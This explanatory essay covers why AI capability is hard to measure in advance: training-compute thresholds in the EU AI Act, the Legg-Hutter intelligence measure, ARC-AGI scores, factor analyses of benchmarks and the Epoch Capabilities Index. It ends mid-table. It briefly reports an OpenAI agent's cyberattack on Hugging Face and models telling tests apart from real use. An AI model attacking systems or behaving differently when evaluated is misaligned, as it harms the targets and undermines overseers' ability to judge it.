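# Measuring AI capability in advance: why intelligence is hard to quantify, and training compute as a stand-in for it

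## Why a rule about AI capability has to be written before the system exists

Some laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) set a threshold, and a system or developer that crosses it takes on further duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. General-purpose models can write, translate, program and answer questions across many subjects, and the thresholds discussed here are aimed at only the most capable few. Legislators would like to identify these models by what they can do, but no accepted scale of general intelligence exists, and nobody knows how to derive a system's abilities from its design. Several laws therefore base their thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

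Timing makes the problem harder, as the European Union's AI Act shows. Negotiators settled its provisions on general-purpose models at the end of 2023, when the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under those provisions until 2 August 2026. Since that date, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must now address dangers including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Days before enforcement began, there had already been a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent, a model set up to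 act on computers by itself, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

A drafter in 2023 therefore had to describe models that companies would start training two or three years later. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined their subject as models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, because many of the practices they proposed would apply before anybody knew whether a model had them. The models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that severe, but they could not reliably predict which later models would, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They suggested identifying candidates at first by looking for very large amounts of computation, and a footnote gave a figure of 10^26 operations, which was perhaps more than any model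 had used by then.

Governments deciding whether to regulate AI systems before they exist face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Legislation is also slow compared with AI development. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year. A drafter in 2023 who trusted that trend should have expected the notable models of 2026 to take about 64 times as much compute as those of 2023.

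### Intelligence, capability and risk

A rule of this kind may target capability, general intelligence or risk, and discussions of AI policy easily confuse the three. Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it well, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a chemical synthesis. General intelligence is the supposed single ability behind good performance across many different tasks. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

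An engineer can't measure any of these directly, but can measure how many chips ran and for how long, how many adjustable numbers the model contains, how much text it was trained on, and its loss, the average error in its predictions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, distinguishes loss, which it calls "performance", from "capabilities", which concern concrete tasks in the real world. It argues that compute has a fairly smooth relationship with performance and a much less predictable one with capabilities.

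To learn about a capability, someone has to give the model a task and see how it does. Success is good evidence that the model can do that task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since it might have succeeded with a better prompt or access to a search engine.

General intelligence requires a further inference, because no single task isolates it. An observer has to infer it from the pattern of results over many tasks, after deciding which tasks to include and whether one ability underlies them at all. Even generality, a more modest idea, is hard to define in law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a precise list of the capabilities such a model must have is not feasible. They instead use an indicative test of more than 10^23 operations in training, plus the ability to generate language, or images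 or video from text. The test has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

Much of the risk from an AI system depends on conditions outside it. Heim and Koessler's examples include whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious actors there are and how able they are, and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. Two countries could therefore run the same model and face different risks. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is useful for a company's internal communications but harmful when a propagandist does it. While building a model, the developer cannot see the context in which it will be used. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation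 is imperfect, and they conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk.

The AI Act works from risk back to training compute. It places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission expects the level of capability that meets this definition to change as models improve.

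### Why the design does not reveal the abilities

An inspector cannot examine the plans for a general-purpose model and list what it will be able to do. This is roughly possible for ordinary software, because programmers write down each function. A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) arranged in layers through which data passes. Developers choose the data and the arrangement of the layers, but a training algorithm sets the numbers, adjusting them a little at a time whenever the model makes an error. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the first layers of an image model may come to detect edges while deeper ones detect faces or objects, although nobody coded either ability. Developers therefore have to find out what a model can do after training it.

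The first and largest stage of the work is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns some chemistry and programming, even though the training objective doesn't specify either subject, because knowing about them helps it predict what people have written about them.

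Post-training is the further training that turns a pre-trained model into something people can use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that after pre-training, the model had a rich understanding of language but did not yet follow instructions as an assistant should. The team then trained it over several rounds on sample instructions and human feedback. In the same stage, they taught it to use tools and saw strong improvements in programming. Another common method rewards a model for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or code.

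Inference means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. One answer takes far less compute than training did, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the compute used for training. So-called reasoning systems use more compute during inference because they work through intermediate steps before answering, which lets them solve harder problems.

A model can therefore gain abilities after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning, the usual form of post-training, typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Yet enhancements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at inference. A developer who forecasts a model's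 abilities from its pre-training plan has to leave these gains out or guess at them.

### Counting the operations

A developer can work out the amount of calculation beforehand, but not its result. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI work a few years ago, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

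For most language models a short formula gives the training total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

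Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 and which newer models have long since overtaken, makes a convenient historical example because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and pre-training ran over 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper reports the same number. A single A100 running at full speed would have needed nearly four thousand years to train the model. The training compute was almost four times the European threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a year earlier.

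Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N in the formula usually counts only the parameters active for each token, as it does in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. A developer can also estimate compute without considering the architecture, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% use, training took about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method, with an error margin of 30%.

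Deciding which compute to count is harder. The Commission asks providers to add up the compute for everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, including post-training. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's average error to compute, rest on pre-training figures, and that measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden for little gain. Their second argument was stronger when fine-tuning took 1% of the total than it would be for a developer that uses much of its compute after pre-training.

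### What is known before training, before release and after release

Before training starts, a developer knows the architecture, planned data, chips and budget, and so can estimate compute fairly well. Companies also have a financial reason to get the estimate right, since Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. The Commission therefore expects providers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the figure crosses the threshold. Nobody can test the model's capabilities at this point, because it doesn't exist yet. A developer can only forecast them from smaller models, though the Commission will consider such forecasts from a provider who argues that its model does not belong in the top category. A rule that applies this early can still affect the training itself, for instance by requiring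 good security before there is a model to steal.

Once training ends, testers can observe what the model can do, but they see only part of it. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model exhaustively because it might be good at so many tasks. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in practice. By this point the developer has spent most of the money, so holding the model back is expensive. And because the model exists, the company may already be using it internally and a thief could copy it.

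Some information about a model becomes available only after its release, including how many people use it, what they use it for, and what goes wrong. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems, and years after GPT-3 was first deployed, one user came across a string of characters that made it malfunction. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that some abilities come to light only after a million people have the model. By then a regulator may have little left to decide, because no authority can recall a model's weights once anyone can download them. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

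The best evidence about a model thus tends to arrive when it is least useful for prevention, and rival proposals deal with that differently. Some would base a developer's duties on training compute, which the developer knows earliest. Others would use facts about the developer, such as its spending or revenue, and a third group would use the capabilities a model shows in tests. Heim and Koessler favour using compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

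## Formal definitions of intelligence and whether they can be used to measure it

Legislators would not need a stand-in such as training compute if they had a formula that could measure any AI system's general intelligence. Researchers have proposed such formulas, and the most ambitious comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only compare people with other people, whereas some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter drew on experts' definitions of human intelligence to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

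### The Legg-Hutter measure

An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, written μ, is whatever the agent acts on. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward conveys the goal without language, as treats do in dog training. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one head wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, but a good player notices if they are biased and changes the guess.

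An agent's success in one environment is V, the total reward it is expected to collect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 per round after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by allowing only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. How much early rewards count relative to later ones is then part of each environment's definition.

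For the "wide range", they take every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour, including its probabilities, a computer program could generate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. The whole formula is:

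Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it does one complicated thing well and nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

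Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. They think a test of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for reasoning this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement is serious because different weights can produce a different ranking of agents.

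### Why the formula gives no readings

Nobody can compute K in general. To know that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A researcher who finds a short program has an upper limit on K, but usually can't know whether a shorter one exists.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, and presented their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggested that a test could generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and called the task "not straightforward". Replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time makes the complexity computable. José Hernández-Orallo's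 C-Test does this for puzzles like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j, for example, has a complexity of 9. People who took the C-Test got plausible scores, but Legg and Hutter object that its puzzles require an agent only to predict, not to act.

Approximation therefore partly solves the first problem, but it doesn't stop K from depending on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. The code for a card game is much shorter in a language that has a built-in command for shuffling.

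Suppose that agent A is good at mazes and agent B at cards. A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, B earns the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else. On one machine the shortest program for the maze has 3 bits and the shortest for the card game has 5, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On another machine the lengths are the other way round. Counting only these two environments, the scores are:

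| | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.041 | 0.116 |

A is nearly three times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and the reverse is true on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, whatever the object. In the toy case the difference is 2 bits. A constant like this hardly matters for an object whose shortest description runs to millions of bits. It also does little harm to prediction, because K limits the number of errors made by Ray Solomonoff's theoretical method for predicting sequences, and a different machine therefore adds only a fixed number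 of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that compression and prediction work, in this sense, on any universal machine.

The invariance theorem limits how much K can vary between reference machines, but the intelligence score can still depend heavily on the choice of machine. The score weights each environment by 2^−K, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight. If the program that translates between two machines is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or roughly 10^30. The environments that dominate the sum have short programs, so the constant is large compared with their K. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

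Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on how the environments are weighted, and they called the measure "entirely subjective". For any agent, even AIXI, they define an environment that gives no reward forever after that agent's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other. They then choose weights that give this environment almost all of the total. The agent's score drops to nearly zero, while agents that begin differently score nearly 1. They also prove the converse, that for any computable policy, including doing nothing at all, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as one likes.

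Those machines are contrived, and one could try to allow only natural ones, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but as Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the standard. This requirement could still admit some of their own bad machines, such as one that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen minimum. With the minimum at 0.001, this machine needs a translator of only 10 bits to imitate the ordinary machine, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple.

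### The no free lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem, proved by David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), seems to undermine any measure of general ability. It concerns search algorithms, which look for good values of an unknown function by trying one point after another. If there are finitely many points and possible values, and every possible function counts equally, then all algorithms that never try the same point twice do equally well on average.

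Three closed boxes may each contain a coin or be empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens two boxes from left to right. Another also opens two, but uses the contents of the first to decide which to open next. Averaged over all eight arrangements, both find exactly one coin, because whatever a searcher has seen so far, the next box contains a coin in half of the remaining arrangements.

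The no-free-lunch theorem gives all problems equal weight, and under that assumption an agent can only gain on some problems by losing on others. Some people infer that general intelligence is a meaningless idea, and Legg and Hutter cite Bruce Edmonds as arguing that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure does not use equal weights. Real problems are not equally likely either. If every function were equally likely, past observations would carry no information about the next one, but food tends to be where it was yesterday and most sentences follow a grammar. An agent that learns from such regularities can do better on a very large number of real problems than an agent that doesn't.

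So the theorem does not rule out general intelligence, but nobody can rank agents by general ability without assuming which problems count and how much. In the Legg-Hutter measure, that assumption comes from the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter knew of no broader theorem of this kind that would limit what computable agents can achieve on their measure, but they left open whether one might exist.

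### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, proposed a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data. A program that has played millions of games of chess may beat a person who has played ten, even if the person learns much more efficiently. Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

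Legg and Hutter had considered efficiency but left it out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. That objection is about efficient use of computing resources, while Chollet's definition is mainly about efficient use of experience. Legg and Hutter note that their measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data, so the two definitions are more similar than they seem.

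Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to hold priors and experience constant. They draw only on "core knowledge" that people have without schooling, such as the idea that objects persist, and each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

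ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to complete each level compared with the number humans need, so it penalises blind trial and error. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had expressed hope that the benchmark would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI systems learn. Humans could solve every game, whereas the best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

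Six months later the gap had almost closed, but only with one of two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that the model scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. With this harness, it also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, it scored 62.7%.

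The latest scores differ by similar amounts. The first three columns below come from ARC Prize's official results table, which lists the GPT and Gemini models' adapter scores for ARC-AGI-3. The standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, results table | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
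| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the official table, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness. A choice of software reverses the ranking, which makes this a small, practical example of the reference-machine problem.

The standard harness has the advantage of treating every company's model alike, but it discards a model's reasoning after each move and so underrates the model's capability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, which did badly at these puzzle games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol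 completed all six levels after OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and compressed its history.

A high score is also not enough to show efficient learning as Chollet defines it, because his definition takes experience into account and outsiders don't know how much relevant experience a model has had. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation concludes that developers had, by accident or design, trained their models on material like its first two tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither the code nor the test. Developers can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. Models tend to score lower on hidden puzzles than on published ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found differences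 of 5 to 38 percentage points among eight systems with both kinds of score on ARC-AGI-1, though the hidden set may also be harder.

Efficiency can be measured in moves, money or training data. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game but not the model's reasoning or tool use, so a system isn't penalized for reasoning longer before each move. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows cost separately, plotted against the score. A single ranking would require weighting these measures against one another, and Chollet's definition doesn't set weights that everyone would accept.

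The foundation's annual competition keeps costs down by restricting hardware and cutting off internet access, but its scores include knowledge that designers build into their entries. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reports. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It uses an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, surrounded by software that writes and tests programs for the grid puzzles and keeps files of confirmed rules for the games. Frieder attributes the scores to a combination of many design, inference and training choices. Much of the knowledge such an entry applies to these puzzles therefore comes from its designer, and Chollet's definition would count that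 knowledge as a prior and subtract it.

ARC Prize defines human-level general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not equate a perfect score with that ability. It calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target" and plans a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### Measuring before there is a theory

Perhaps we don't need a good definition of something before we can measure it. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people built useful thermometers long before they had a sound theory of heat. They faced a circular problem, because checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires already knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer.

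Scientists learned to measure temperature by gradual correction. They began with the sense of touch, which gave a rough order of hot and cold, and then used instruments that mostly agreed with touch to correct it where it was wrong. They looked for fixed points, such as the boiling of water, and found that even these varied until they controlled the conditions. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied how they were filled, while mercury thermometers differed with the kind of glass, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a theoretical definition of temperature only around the middle of the century. AI researchers could similarly leave the definition of intelligence for later. They could improve their tests by checking them against one another, or they could combine many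 tests into a statistical index.

Legg and Hutter recommend starting with a strong definition of intelligence, even if nobody can fully test for it, and then continuing to improve the tests. They use randomness as an example. If mathematicians had defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could have constructed a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern.

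People developed thermometers before they had an agreed definition of temperature, so the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence is no reason to give up on measuring it. Just as people can roughly rank objects by temperature using touch, AI researchers can roughly rank some systems by capability. Hardly anyone doubts that the models of 2026 are more capable than those of 2020, but it is harder to agree on a ranking when one system is better at mathematics and another at unfamiliar games. Physicists can also compare two bodies in a way that does not depend on the thermometer, because bodies in contact settle at a common temperature, but there is no comparable process for two AI systems.

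Regnault's criterion that instruments of one type should agree is also hard for current tests to meet. The same model's scores differ by 30 or more points between two harnesses for the same games. Human performance can serve as a fixed point, but it depends on which people the testers recruit, and it cannot be used to compare systems that have exceeded it. Most importantly, water does not adapt to the thermometer, whereas AI developers see the published puzzles, have a commercial reason to do well on them, and can train their models accordingly. Legg and Hutter's constructed sequence is therefore a closer parallel than boiling water.

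Scientists worked with inconsistent thermometers for decades, but a legal threshold requires a measurement that regulators and companies both accept when the threshold is applied. If a law had set its threshold at 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best systems scored below 1%, models would have crossed it within six months. Gemini 4 Argon would now be far above the threshold with one harness and 0.2 points below it with the other.

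## Whether test scores show one general ability in AI systems

The ranking of two models on one test can change with the software around them, so many researchers combine the results of several tests. A combined score is most informative if the models that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at programming, law and reading. Otherwise, two models with the same average could be good at entirely different things. Psychologists have studied whether people's abilities go together in this way for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

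### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. The correlation between classics and French was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For mathematics and music it was 0.51, and the lowest, for music and telling notes apart, was 0.40. Psychologists call a pattern where all the correlations are positive a positive manifold.

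Spearman suggested that one general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on every test, along with abilities specific to each. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the observed correlations between tests. When there is only one factor, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. If two tests share nothing except the general factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, the loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music. Multiplying them gives 0.84 for classics and French and 0.49 for mathematics and music, close to the correlations he observed.

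Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor explains. This share averages about 63% across Spearman's six measures. In modern studies of people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

Psychologists agree that scores on different tests correlate, but not on why. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills and each test requires six of them. Any two tests must then share at least two skills, so their scores will tend to rise together. Because the statistical pattern is not enough to establish that a single capacity causes it, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the pattern "psychometric g" and the capacity "psychological g".

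The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". He meant this definition to serve only until research could improve on it, but it implies that different tests might measure different intelligences. This is less of a problem for people than it sounds, because in research Krakauer cites, separately designed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95.

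### One factor or several in language models

Researchers apply factor analysis to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the mental tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that this analogy is mathematical, so it doesn't require models to think as people do.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, with an average of 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), which together explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so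 a change that improves one ability may harm another. However, the sample was small for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), a much larger study, found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, including mathematical knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

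The choice of tests may explain some of the factor's strength. Three of the 12 tests were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99, and none of the 12 involved spatial reasoning. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. With only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or learned achievement.

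More recent work mostly finds one large factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the number of factors depends partly on a study's rule for when to stop adding them. Kaiser's rule, a common choice, keeps every factor that explains more variance than an average test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors that explain more variance than those found in random data of the same size. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study that used Kaiser's rule and a target for total variance, and found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

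Release dates can also make the general factor look stronger than it is. Developers build each generation of models to improve on the last, so in a sample that covers several years, newer models tend to score higher than older ones on every test. Krakauer examined this effect in 19 models and five benchmarks using principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and still explained 77% after he removed the part of each score that release date could predict. Shared improvement over time therefore accounts for only part of the pattern.

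Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning systems appeared. He acknowledges that the later group, with four models, is too small to establish a change. When he analysed the models from all periods together, the first component explained over 90% of the variance.

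Other studies have found abilities that seem partly separate from the general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) identifies a common factor in the creative performance of 83 models across six domains, and this factor remains after controlling for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a first component that accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores and a second of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at carrying out tasks on computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

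Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

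If one underlying ability drives scores across subjects, a regulator could infer a good deal about a model's abilities in chemistry from its scores in mathematics and programming. If the scores rise together only because developers train their models on everything, a company that focused on one dangerous field could break the pattern, and the inference would no longer hold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

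The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind. They wanted to compare models over many years, which no single benchmark allows. Early language models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent ones would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of understanding sentences. The index links easy and hard tests through models that have taken both. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

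It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The central formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is the score a model should get on a benchmark, as a fraction of the maximum. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure estimates C, D and α together from the published results. A benchmark gets a high D if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

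Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can rise at very different rates as capability increases. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's, and the others are calculated from the formula.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
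|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
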